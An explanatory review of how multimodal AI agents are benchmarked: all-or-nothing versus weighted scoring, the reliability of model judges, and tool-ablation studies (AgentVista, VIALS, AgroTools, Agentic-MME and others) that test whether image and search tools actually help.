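Qwen3.5-Plus met every requirement on 41% of TOBench tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 met 57% of MKA's harder criteria, counted by weight. These two ways of scoring can give very different numbers for the same work.

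Suppose every task has ten equally weighted criteria, and an agent meets each one independently with probability 0.95. It averages 95% under weighted credit, but passes only 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of the tasks if it has to meet all ten criteria. With 70 criteria per task, about as many as in MKA, it would pass 3%.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Average under weighted credit | Passes all 10 | Passes all 70 |
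|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.06% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 3% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 49% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 93% |

By the same arithmetic, if every TOBench task had ten independent checks, a model that passed 41% of tasks would meet about 91% of the checks, and people would meet 99.4%.

There is no exact way to convert one kind of score into the other, because failures aren't independent. An agent that averages 95% on ten criteria fails one criterion for every two tasks. It passes only 50% of tasks if no task has more than one failed criterion, but 95% if all the failures are in a few tasks that it fails completely. In MKA, about 30% of criteria depend on earlier ones, so misreading one dimension on a blueprint can make an agent fail several criteria.

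All-or-nothing scoring gives a budget with one extra chair the same score as an empty file. Weighted credit can give a high score to a product that a single mistake makes useless. MKA's criteria have an average weight of about 2.6, so a typical task has around 187 points. A report that meets every criterion except one of the highest weight would still score about 97%, even if that criterion was whether a building design is safe.

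A test could usefully report both the weighted score and the share of products that met every essential criterion. VisualToolBench similarly requires agents to meet all criteria with a weight of 4 or 5. Singh and colleagues label criteria as primary or secondary, but 94.5% are primary, so requiring all the primary ones would be almost as strict as requiring every criterion.

### Can a model judge see visual faults?

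M3-Bench's judges graded a run mainly from its text, but a judge of slides or drawings has to open the files. MKA's judge is an agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. It gets the tested agent's files and final message, the original request and the rubric. It doesn't get the input files, because each criterion includes the expected value. It returns a verdict and a reason for each criterion.

The judge is instructed to render documents as images first, because programs that extract text often miss calculated values or the contents of tables. It is also instructed to export spreadsheets as plain data, because a wide table can run off the rendered page. These steps should catch many faults that a simple script would miss.

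Singh and colleagues compared the judge's grades with those of three human experts on each of 50 products. The judge agreed with an expert 96.2% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. Chance alone would give 57.6% agreement between judge and expert. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.962 − 0.576)/(1 − 0.576), or 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement.

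When the judge made a mistake, it was usually too lenient. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts marked as failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most experts marked as passed. If these rates held for the whole benchmark, an agent that truly met a share *p* of the criteria would score 0.979*p* + 0.071(1 − *p*). Fable's 56.6% would then correspond to a true score of about 54.5%. The order of the models wouldn't change unless the judge treated some of them more leniently than others.

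All-or-nothing scoring would be much more sensitive to these errors. If the errors were independent, a perfect product with 70 criteria would pass only 23% of the time (0.979⁷⁰). Singh and colleagues give a similar reason for not reporting how often models meet every criterion.

The agreement study is good evidence that the judge can check facts and figures, but much weaker evidence that it can see visual faults. The team used only criteria with weights of 3 to 5 and concentrated on factual, quantitative and structural requirements. The experts agreed 99.8% of the time, probably because they were checking things like whether a total is right. They would surely disagree more about whether a slide looks cluttered. Singh and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to minor formatting checks.

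Some faults may also be too small for the judge to detect. The example command in its instructions renders pages at 150 pixels per inch, so 8-point type is about 17 pixels high. The judge can zoom in, but it first needs some sign that something is wrong. With interactive web pages, it sometimes read the code without running it and marked working features as failures.

The judge might also favour models from its own family. Google chose an OpenAI judge to avoid favouring Gemini, and Singh and colleagues see no sign that it favours OpenAI, since GPT-6 Astra came last of the four. But Astra could have come last even if the judge had raised its score by a few points. Grading the same files with a judge from another company would be a better test for this bias.

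There are no published figures on how well TOBench's vision judge agrees with people. People scored 94% on the benchmark. If the same checkers graded their work, that score suggests the checkers rarely reject good work, but it doesn't show how often they accept bad work.

Researchers could test the judge directly by planting faults. They could take 200 good slides and drawings and make a faulty copy of each by moving a logo off the page, covering a label or swapping two colours in a chart's legend. The judge would grade all 400 files without being told which were faulty. Researchers could then count how many planted faults it caught and how often it reported a fault in a good original.

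Qualities that are harder to define, such as whether a presentation looks professional, may be easier to judge by comparing two outputs than by grading each one separately. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines such comparisons with a rubric in AA-Briefcase, its test of office work.

### What private tasks gain and cost

If a test's tasks and rubrics are public, they can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can tune a model to meet the rubrics. The model's score then rises, but its work for real clients doesn't improve as much. MKA keeps its 200 tasks private for this reason. When Artificial Analysis updated its Intelligence Index in September 2026, it also gave more weight to private test sets to prevent gaming.

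The tasks aren't completely private, though, because testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers means sending the tasks to that developer. Google built MKA and has models on its leaderboard. Artificial Analysis runs the public leaderboard independently, which makes the scores more trustworthy but can't remove any bias in the choice of tasks. An Anthropic model came first, which is mildly reassuring.

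The main drawback is that outsiders can't look for mistakes in the tasks. If a rubric gave the wrong floor area for a blueprint, every agent that read the blueprint correctly would lose points, and no one outside the project could find out why. Outsiders also can't check whether the rubrics reward a style that suits one company's models.

Google has published ten other tasks in full, one per industry, with their files and rubrics. They give outsiders a good idea of what the benchmark tests, but ten are too few to check its results. Judging by the spread of Fable's scores across the private tasks, a score based on ten tasks would have a margin of error of about 16 points, and Fable leads Carbon by only about two.

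## How well do agents combine image inspection, search and code?

To assess roofs for solar panels, an MKA agent has to read maps, look up data and calculate with both. A grade for the finished report doesn't show how much each tool contributed. AgentVista, from February 2026, uses questions that need the same mix of skills but have short answers. It also retests two models with some of the tools removed.

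### A home-renovation task

*AgentVista* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who sends three images and asks how much flooring material will cost. The user likes the flooring in the first image and wants to lay similar vinyl planks from the second. The planks are for the room in the third image, and that room corresponds to a door on the right of the first.

The agent has to compare the floors, zooming in where necessary, and find the planks on Home Depot's website. It also has to confirm which room the user means. The bedroom appears in a reversed view, so the agent rotates one image to match the other. It then calculates 14.75 × 10.5 × 3.28 and answers $507.99.

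The first two numbers are presumably the sides of the room in feet, and the third is the price per square foot. If the agent chose a neighbouring room of 12 by 10.5 feet, it would answer $413.28, even with the right planks, price and arithmetic. The expected answer also assumes the user can buy exactly 154.875 square feet. Shops usually sell planks by the carton, so an agent that rounded up to whole cartons might give more useful advice but still be marked wrong.

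### From 300,000 images to 209 tasks

Most of the images came from two public sites where people try out vision models. The rest came from the annotators' own lives and from private forums where people ask for help. Su and colleagues cut the collection down in four stages:

| Stage | What the team did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Claude Opus 4 rejected images with too little detail and proposed questions for the others; people screened the results | 568 candidates |
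| Rewriting | Experts turned the questions into realistic requests with short, checkable answers, and recorded the evidence and tool steps | 315 tasks |
| Execution | The team checked the answers with real tools, kept tasks that needed at least two kinds of tool, and removed any that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved without tools | 241 tasks |
| Verification | One group checked the visual evidence and answers, and another retraced the recorded steps | 209 tasks |

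Each task took about four hours to make, and experts needed about half an hour to solve one.

The agent has four tools: web search, image search, a page reader and a code interpreter. Image search accepts text or an image. The page reader returns only text, so to see a product the agent has to search for a photo separately. In the code interpreter, the agent can crop, enlarge and measure the user's images and do calculations. The agent can make one tool call per turn and has up to 30 turns. GPT-4.1 then compares the agent's final answer with the reference.

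### Scores and numbers of turns

Gemini 3 Pro did best of the 14 models, with 27.3%. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Tasks solved (of 209) | Score | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57 | 27.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51 | 24.4% | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 24.4% | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48 | 23.0% | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 17.7% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 17.7% | 1.7 |
| Grok 4 | 31 | 14.8% | 16.4 |
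| o4-mini | 13 | 6.2% | 1.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro solved only six more tasks than GPT-5, and chance could plausibly explain any gap smaller than about 17 tasks near the top of the table. The order also varies by subject. On the 42 commerce tasks, which include finding the nut-free chocolate sauce with the least sugar, GPT-5 solved ten and Gemini 3 Pro solved seven.

Across all 14 models, those that took more turns on average tended to score higher (rank correlation about 0.5), partly because o4-mini and some other weak models hardly used their tools. With so few models, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. Some models also took many turns without scoring higher. Grok 4 took more than twice as many as Gemini 3 Pro and solved about half as many tasks, while GPT-4.1 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 with about a sixth of the turns.

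As of February 2026, the leaderboard on the *AgentVista* project site lists the same 14 models. Newer models would surely do better, as they have on VisualToolBench.

### Why several images didn't make a task harder

An agent with three photos has more to read and more chances to confuse one with another. Even so, 13 of the 14 models did better on tasks with several images than on tasks with one. Gemini 3 Pro solved 21 of 57 tasks with several images (36.8%) and 36 of 152 with one (23.7%). Over all the models, the averages were 23.4% and 16.5%. (The paper's summary of the dataset gives the split as 58 and 151, but the published percentages only fit 57 and 152.)

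Su and colleagues attribute this to the evidence that extra views add. In the renovation task, for example, the first photo helps the agent identify the room in the third. If a task has only one cluttered photo and the important label is blurred, the agent has no second angle to check.

This is plausible, but the two groups contain different tasks, and the ones with several images may just be easier. The 13 models' results are also not independent confirmations, because all the models attempted the same 57 tasks. A better test would compare scores with and without the extra images on tasks that can still be solved from one image.

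### What happened when the tools were removed

Su and colleagues ran a tool ablation, testing Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with search tools only, image tools only and no tools. The table gives the number of tasks solved in each setting.

| Model | All tools | Search only | Image tools only | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57 (27.3%) | 55 (26.3%) | 42 (20.1%) | 38 (18.2%) |
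| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 (17.7%) | 28 (13.4%) | 36 (17.2%) | 28 (13.4%) |

The team concludes that combining image tools with search helps on the benchmark, since both models did best with all the tools. They also conclude that Gemini reads images well enough to benefit mainly from search, while Claude depends more on manipulating the image.

Most of the gaps are too small to support this. If we treat the runs as independent, a gap needs to be about 17 tasks for Gemini or 14 for Claude to exceed the usual 95% margin. Only two gaps are that large, both for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 19 more tasks with all its tools than with none, and 17 more with search alone. This is fairly good evidence that search helped Gemini.

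The evidence that combining tools helps is much weaker. Gemini solved two more tasks with search, image tools and code than with search alone, and Claude solved one more with image tools and search than with image tools alone. Claude's gain of nine tasks from the full set of tools is also within the margin of error.

The contrast between the models is more suggestive. Gemini completed 13 more tasks with search than with image tools, while Claude completed eight fewer. That difference of 21 tasks is just within the margin of error of about 22. Every run used the same tasks, so comparing the runs task by task could reveal smaller effects than comparing totals.

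Gemini 3 Pro also solved 38 tasks with no tools, although the designers wanted every tool call to be necessary. Their filter removed only the tasks that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve without tools.

### Where the agents went wrong

Su and colleagues sorted the failures of four of the models by cause. Misreading the image was the most common cause for all four, followed by stating facts that neither the images nor the search results supported.

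In one failed task, Gemini 3 Pro had to identify a university arena from a photo. It cropped and enhanced the blurry logo on the court, then ran three reverse image searches, none of which found a match. It then guessed the University of St. Thomas from the roof and running track, and used its last three calls to collect pictures of that university's arena. The right answer was UNC. The model recognized that the logo was important but couldn't read it, and its later searches reinforced the wrong guess.

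Gemini 3 Flash assigned the error labels from the agents' trajectories. It solved only 21% of the tasks itself, so it may often have missed what another model had misread. Each failure also got just one label, although causes can overlap. When Gemini 3 Pro mistook scarred tissue on a plant's roots for a nursery plug, the paper classed this as an unsupported fact, but it could equally count as a misreading. The exact shares are therefore less reliable than the finding that visual errors are the most common type, which is still plausible because VisualToolBench found the same with other models and tasks.

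Successful runs can contain mistakes too. Gemini 3 Pro correctly judged a pair of Dior trainers to be fake, largely because of a sticker marked "A8513". According to the paper, a web search confirmed that the sticker was a sign of a counterfeit. In the fuller log on the *AgentVista* site, however, a search for the code found nothing, and the model relied on the code's unusual format. The sticker isn't among the three visual clues in the reference answer. Since there were only two possible verdicts, the model could have reached the right one by chance.

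### Sixteen attempts at each task

Su and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash attempt each of the 209 tasks 16 times. At least one attempt was right on 108 tasks (51.7%). Because a user needs a single answer, the team then had the model choose the best of its own attempts, and its choice was right on 64 tasks (30.6%).

Picking an attempt at random would have given about 38 correct answers, so the selection step gained 26 of the 70 extra correct answers that a perfect selector would have added. It failed on 44 tasks where a correct answer was available. A model that can't tell which of two image crops it has misread will probably also struggle to choose the correct answer from two attempts.

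The 51.7% is a generous upper limit, because an agent that guessed "real" or "fake" at random 16 times would almost certainly be right at least once. The agent failed all 16 attempts on 101 tasks. If every task had been equally hard, with an 18% chance of success per attempt, it would have solved about 96% of them at least once.

The experiment also shows how misleading a single run can be. Gemini 3 Flash's leaderboard score is 44 tasks, about six more than its average over the 16 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 is also six tasks, and some of the gaps in the tool ablation are smaller.

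### A test where image tools helped much more

*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 161 questions about images from biology laboratories, such as gels, cell counts and maps of DNA. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts answered them independently to check the reference answers. Someone who knows how to read the image can usually find the answer in it.

The team ran several models with and without code tools for cropping, enlarging and measuring. Scores are averages over three runs. The last column shows how many times more tokens the models used with tools.

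| Model and harness | No tools | Code tools | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139× |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28× |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 26.5% | 49.1% | 40× |
| Grok 4.6, OpenCode | 20.5% | 45.8% | 37× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 26.5% | 40.4% | 11× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenCode | 21.5% | 35.2% | 285× |
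| GLM-4.6V, OpenCode | 10.8% | 7.0% | 10× |

In VIALS, Claude Opus 5 gained 41 percentage points, or about 67 tasks. In AgentVista, with image tools alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained eight tasks and Gemini 3 Pro gained four. The differences between the gains on the two benchmarks are far too large to be due to chance, but they could have several causes. The models in VIALS are newer and may use their tools better. The tasks also differ. Measuring a gel more carefully can answer a VIALS question, but a sharper view of a beer can may not reveal how much alcohol the beer contains. Testing the newer models in AgentVista's four settings would help separate these explanations.

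The harness also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly nine points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in the open-source OpenCode, using about 3.5 times as many tokens. Claude Opus 5 did about equally well in OpenCode and in Anthropic's own harness. GLM-4.6V did worse with tools than without them, so access to tools alone isn't enough to improve results.

Lau and colleagues also classified the errors that models made without tools. Between 83% and 93% of these errors involved reading or interpreting the image, and every model's most common error was miscounting or mismeasuring. A language model assigned the labels, as in AgentVista, but the large gains from cropping and measuring are independent evidence that many of the errors were visual.

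### Three right answers out of three

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) scores the same 161 tasks more strictly. Each model has code and image-viewing tools and attempts every task three times. A task counts only if all three answers are right. Artificial Analysis' reason is that scientists can't rely on a result that changes between runs.

If a model has probability *p*ᵢ of solving task *i* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, there are three natural scores:

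- average accuracy = the mean of *p*ᵢ
- right at least once in three runs (pass@3) = the mean of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)³
- right in all three runs (pass^3) = the mean of *p*ᵢ³

A model that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 60% on average accuracy, pass@3 and pass^3. A model with a 60% chance of solving each task also averages 60%, but it scores 94% on pass@3 and 22% on pass^3.

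Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026 with 64%, or 103 tasks, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 101. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%. All five scores are within the margin of error. Comparing the 64% with Claude Opus 5's 65.8% in the original paper understates Gemini 4 Carbon's result, because the 65.8% was an average of three runs and would have been lower if all three had to be right.

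The gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra depends heavily on how repeated attempts are scored. Both solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but Kimi solved only 45% all three times, against Astra's 63%. These figures imply an average accuracy of 55% to 65% for Kimi and 67% to 71% for Astra, so the 18-point gap would shrink to between 2 and 16 points if the benchmark reported averages.

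Which score is more useful depends on how people use the model. The average matters most to someone who runs it once and trusts the answer. Running it three times reveals when the answers disagree, so unstable errors are easier to catch than repeated ones. Three runs can be inexpensive, depending on the model. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.06 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 30 times as much.

### Does more inspection help?

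Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored one point higher. One task shows how such different amounts of work can lead to the same answer. It uses a gel in which proteins of different weights have travelled different distances, with a scale of known weights up the side. The model must find the spot labelled 22 and say which weight range it falls in. The answer is 40–50 kDa (kilodaltons, a unit of molecular weight).

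| Model | Turns | What it did | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | Viewed the image, enlarged it fourfold and looked again | 40–50 kDa, correct |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | Cropped the area, increased the contrast, measured positions and calculated the weight | 40–50 kDa, correct |
| Grok 4.7 | 27 | Drew grids and guide lines, and viewed images 20 times | 50–70 kDa, wrong |

Claude's measurements help explain Grok's mistake. The printed "22" is level with about 53 kDa on the scale, the tip of its arrow with 49.7 kDa and the faint spot with 48.7 kDa. In an image 409 pixels high, the label and the spot are only 13 pixels apart. The tip of the arrow is within about a pixel of the 50 kDa line.

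Grok placed the arrow tip on that line and cited the label and arrow to justify the higher range. Artificial Analysis infers that Grok measured the annotation instead of the spot. If so, more precise guide lines wouldn't have helped. Claude's extra work produced a calculation that anyone can inspect, while Astra's quick look depended entirely on reading the enlarged image correctly.

Artificial Analysis also reports that more intelligent models tend to call fewer tools, the opposite of the weak trend in AgentVista. Neither pattern shows whether extra calls improve results, because hard tasks prompt more calls and also cause more failures, and models differ in many ways besides how often they use tools. To measure the effect, researchers could run one model on the same tasks with limits of, say, 5, 10 and 30 calls. If the score stopped rising after 10 calls, further calls would mostly add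 cost.

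## Does a correct answer show that the tools helped?

In one recorded run, an agent has to say what a glove in a street-food photo is made of. It writes and runs a short Python program, then gives the right answer. But the program only loads and displays the photo, without cropping or enlarging it. Another model, which has no tools, answers correctly from the same photo on its first try.

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, use this run to show why a correct answer after a tool call proves little about whether the tool helped. To find out how common such calls are, they tested two small open agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, on about 28,000 questions from 15 benchmarks covering photos, text in images, charts and maths. Both agents write code to edit images or do calculations.

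### Five settings

The team compared five settings:

- **Tools on.** The agent runs as its developers released it.
- **Tools forbidden.** The same agent gets a prompt that tells it to reason in text and not to write code.
- **Trained without tools.** A separate model of similar size learns from the same pool of questions as DeepEyesV2, but from worked solutions that contain no tool calls. It still sees the images.
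- **Result blanked.** The agent's call stays in the record, but an empty placeholder replaces the result before the agent writes its final answer.
- **Call removed.** The result stays in the record, but the call that produced it is gone.

The first three settings test whether tools let an agent solve more problems. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools on, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the two tool-free models. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

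### Corrections and new errors

When an agent calls a tool, its answer can be compared with the answer it gives without tools. Each can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. DeepEyesV2 called a tool on almost every question. The table compares it with the same model when tools were forbidden.

| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without tools** | Success preserved: 52.3% | Error introduced: 9.4% |
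| **Wrong without tools** | Error corrected: 9.3% | Failure unrepaired: 29.0% |

DeepEyesV2 therefore answered 61.6% of questions correctly with tools (52.3 + 9.3) and 61.7% without them (52.3 + 9.4). With tools, it gained about 2,600 correct answers and lost about as many.

The balance between corrected answers and new errors varied by benchmark. On ChartQA, a test of reading charts, the agent corrected 8.8% of answers with tools on and introduced errors in 3.8%. On WeMath, a maths test, it corrected 9.4% and introduced errors in 13.0%.

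*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) found a similar balance for individual calls. Its agent ran on Qwen3-VL-30B and had tools for tasks such as reading text, detecting objects and estimating depth. The team made the agent choose an answer just before and just after each of 15,782 calls. The agent switched from wrong to right after 11.8% of calls and from right to wrong after 9.9%. The other 78.3% left its choice unchanged, though some of those results may have helped later in the run.

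A tool can introduce an error by returning false information. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the model whether it could see an object that was in the photo. When they inserted a message that a detector had found the object, the model gave "yes" a probability of 99%. When they inserted a false message that the detector had found nothing, the probability fell to 14%. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised the probability only to 46%.

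The team also trained a small classifier to skip calls that seemed unlikely to help. It cut the agent's calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question with little change in accuracy, so most of the skipped calls probably weren't needed.

### What happens when the result is blank

Guo and colleagues' last two settings test whether an agent needs the result of its call. These are DeepEyesV2's scores on five of the benchmarks:

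| Benchmark | Tools on | Result blanked | Call removed | Tools forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small details in photos) | 82.2 | 83.8 | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| TreeBench (visual reasoning) | 41.5 | 39.0 | 34.1 | 33.1 |
| ChartQA | 88.1 | 87.1 | 80.2 | 83.3 |
| MathVerse (maths with diagrams) | 52.2 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 48.6 |
| WeMath | 37.8 | 36.2 | 29.9 | 43.1 |

On ChartQA, forbidding tools lowered DeepEyesV2's score by 4.8 points, but blanking the tools' results lowered it by only 1.0, so most of the apparent benefit of tools didn't come from what they returned. DeepEyesV2 learned to answer by writing code, so a ban on code may lower its score simply because it isn't used to answering without it.

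MathVerse is an exception. Blanking the tool results lowered the score by 4.2 points, slightly more than forbidding tools altogether, so the agent probably needed the results of its calculations.

Writing code for a tool call may help an agent reason even if the call returns nothing. In the earlier pizza task, an agent that writes `13 + 3` in its code has already read the prices and decided to add them, so it can probably work out the total without the program's output. The experiment tests only the value of the returned result, so a good score with a blank result doesn't mean the call was useless.

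Removing the call but keeping the result often lowered scores more. This is weak evidence that the call matters, because an unexplained number or cropped image is also a strange input for the model, which could itself lower scores.

Thyme's scores hardly changed in either setting, but it had called a tool on only 804 of the roughly 28,000 questions.

### How much the overlap proves

The 93.2% and 96.0% figures compare one attempt with tools to two attempts without them. A problem counts as solvable without tools if either tool-free model gets it right, so the overlap is larger than it would be with only one such model.

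Guo and colleagues also report separate results for the tool-forbidden agents, which allow a fairer comparison. When their benchmark figures are added up, the tool-forbidden version of DeepEyesV2 solved about 85% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools on, and the equivalent figure for Thyme is about 91%. Tools might therefore have been necessary for about 15% of DeepEyesV2's successes and 9% of Thyme's, roughly twice the shares that the headline figures imply.

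An agent may answer a question correctly with tools and incorrectly without them even if the tools didn't help, because its answers vary between runs. When forbidden to use tools, Thyme missed about 1,460 questions that it got right with tools allowed, but it had called a tool on only about 36 of them. The differences on the other questions must come from chance or the changed prompt.

With tools on, DeepEyesV2 also missed about 15% of the questions it had solved with tools forbidden. The similar share it solved with tools but missed without them therefore doesn't prove that tools extend what the agent can do, because the same reasoning would prove that forbidding tools does too.

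If the tools made no difference, we'd expect equal numbers of corrections and new errors. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 37.5% of the questions, and always gets the same result on the rest. If we ran it twice under identical conditions, about 9.4% of questions would change from wrong to right and 9.4% from right to wrong.

The missing control is a second run with tools on. If that run repeated only 85% of the first run's successes, there would be no sign that tools added anything, but if it repeated 97%, tools probably mattered for some of the rest. Guo and colleagues repeated their evaluations but report only that scores moved by at most 1.3 points, and many individual answers could have changed without affecting the total.

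Reading the trajectories doesn't show whether the tools helped either, because a call can look useful even when the agent doesn't need it. The team had a model judge label a call as a genuine contribution if it supplied new, correct information that the agent used properly. The tool-forbidden version of DeepEyesV2 solved 59.7% of the questions where the judge found such calls, close to the 61.7% it solved overall.

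### Small agents that do rely on their tools

Guo and colleagues caution that two agents can't represent the whole field. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six open models, including Thyme and DeepEyes, a predecessor of DeepEyesV2. While each agent worked, they replaced every crop it requested with a random crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. The table shows the percentage of V* questions each agent answered correctly.

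| Agent | No tools | Tools | Tools with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |

The last three agents clearly used the content of their crops, but the drop exaggerates how much tools helped them. They often detected that a crop was wrong and kept requesting new ones, and Mini-o3 reached its call limit in 85% of runs. When the team forced the agents to answer at the limit, their scores recovered only partly. The difference between the first two columns is a better estimate of what tools added, and for Mini-o3 it is 5.5 points. On VisualProbe, another test of fine detail, Mini-o3 gained 21.3 points.

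Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of individual crops. At a given point in the run, let *g* be the probability the agent gives the correct option minus the probability it gives the strongest wrong one. Then:

visual evidence gain = *g*(after the real crop) − *g*(after a random crop)

Suppose an agent has to choose the pack size in the oats photo, and *g* is 0.2 before it crops the label. If *g* rises to 0.9 with the real crop but only to 0.3 with a random one, the visual evidence gain is the difference, 0.6. The other 0.1 of the rise would have happened whatever the crop showed.

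On V*, DeepEyes' *g* rose by an average of 0.41 after real crops and 0.36 after random ones, so most of its added confidence had little to do with the crop's contents. Qwen3-VL-8B's *g* rose by 0.20 after real crops and hardly at all after random ones. But Qwen also made many unnecessary calls, because *g* was already above 0.95 in 64% of cases. On its other calls, the average visual evidence gain was 0.55.

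Developers can also train agents to make useful calls. *FaithEyes* (2026) scales the agent's reward for using tools by the share of its calls that helped.

### Tasks that need outside facts

Most answers in Guo and colleagues' benchmarks are in the image or can be worked out from it. Tools should matter more when the agent needs facts it can't see and may not know, like the current price of oats.

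*Towards Long-horizon Agentic Multimodal Search* (2026) gives results for GPT-5 with and without a framework for using search tools. With the framework, GPT-5's score rose from 33.3% to 63.7% on MMSearch but fell from 19.1% to 17.2% on MMSearch-Plus, so access to search doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the right facts. On AgentVista, search accounted for most of Gemini 3 Pro's gain from tools.

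A larger model doesn't always gain from working as an agent. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn rules and procedures from visual material. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 19.6% when it answered directly and 18.6% as an agent, while GPT-5.4 rose from 26.5% to 31.4%. These percentages fit a test of 102 tasks, which means Claude solved one fewer task as an agent and GPT-5.4 solved five more, so both changes could easily be due to chance.

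### AgroTools

*AgroTools* builds a comparison with and without tools into the benchmark. Ye, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgroTools*, describe 539 questions about 1,097 farming images, with 14 tools for jobs such as identifying pests, counting fruit and measuring changes in farmland. Each model works in three modes:

- In no-tool mode, it answers from the images and the question.
- In step-by-step mode, it gets the correct history up to some point and has to predict the next step.
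- In end-to-end mode, it plans and runs the whole task itself.

The table shows final-answer scores out of 100 for six of the 13 models.

| Model | No tools | End-to-end with tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.5 | 62.7 | +38.2 |
| GLM-4.6V | 13.9 | 52.2 | +38.3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 18.9 | 48.6 | +29.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.5 | 40.7 | +23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0 | 25.4 | +4.5 |
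| Janus-Pro-7B | 13.9 | 1.9 | −12.0 |

Ten models improved with tools and three got worse. Ye and colleagues suggest that long tool instructions and strict output formats confuse weaker models.

The largest gains are far bigger than any in Guo and colleagues' study, partly because the tools in AgroTools are specialised. A tool that identifies a pest or estimates tree canopy height may provide information that the model can't get by enlarging the photo. The team also built the tools after writing the questions, so a farmer with a general set of tools and their own questions might see smaller gains.

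The comparison omits tasks that require plots or processing of special image formats, because a model can't complete them without tools. This makes the two modes easier to compare but excludes tasks where tools are essential. The benchmark could instead report those tasks separately, with a no-tool score of zero.

In step-by-step mode, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the reference tool 92% of the time and gave matching arguments 47% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so only 52% and 26% of the time, partly because it often tried to answer too early. Yet GPT-5.4 scored 22 points higher on the finished tasks. A benchmark that graded only agreement with the reference would have ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro higher.

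### Agentic-MME

*Agentic-MME* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds checks on what the tools returned. It has 418 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Level 1 tasks need one image operation, such as a crop. Level 3 tasks may need several rounds of image editing and web search, for example to identify a blurred logo. Agents can use 13 image operations and four search tools.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 30.2% of the tasks without tools and 56.3% with them. On Level 3, its score rose from 7.5% to 33.3%. (The 23.0% in the paper's abstract is its Level 3 score when it writes code instead of calling ready-made tools.) These gains are large, but the way Wei and colleagues chose the tasks favours tools, because annotators asked a strong model such as Gemini 3 Pro to describe each image and then wrote questions about details it had missed.

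The team also ran two other models with different sets of tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Tools available | Gemini 3 Flash, all | Gemini 3 Flash, Level 3 | Qwen3-VL-235B, all | Qwen3-VL-235B, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 15.2 | 31.9 | 7.4 |
| Image tools | 47.6 | 18.8 | 36.9 | 6.3 |
| Search | 46.7 | 22.2 | 37.1 | 11.1 |
| Both | 52.2 | 27.2 | 42.9 | 19.2 |

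Level 3 has only about 81 tasks, too few to confirm Wei and colleagues' conclusion that image tools and search reinforce each other there. They base this conclusion on Qwen gaining much more from both together than from either one alone. Qwen solved about six tasks with no tools, five with image tools, nine with search and 15 with both. If the separate effects added up, it would have solved about eight with both. The extra seven are within the margin of error of about 11 tasks.

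The paper's main results also list Qwen's Level 3 score with both kinds of tool as 10.1%, instead of 19.2%. If 10.1% is correct, using both would be no better than using search alone. Gemini's gain from using both was close to the sum of its gains from each kind of tool.

The benchmark has more than 2,000 checkpoints that help show where agents go wrong. For image operations, one check is whether the agent used a visual tool at the right step, and another is whether the resulting image contained the evidence the agent needed. On Level 3, Gemini 3 Pro passed the first check 87.5% of the time but the second only 28.8%. It often cropped or changed the image in the wrong way.

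These checks would show that redisplaying the street-food photo added nothing, but they can't show whether the agent used the evidence in a good crop or already knew the answer. The benchmark would need controls like those of Wang and colleagues to test that.

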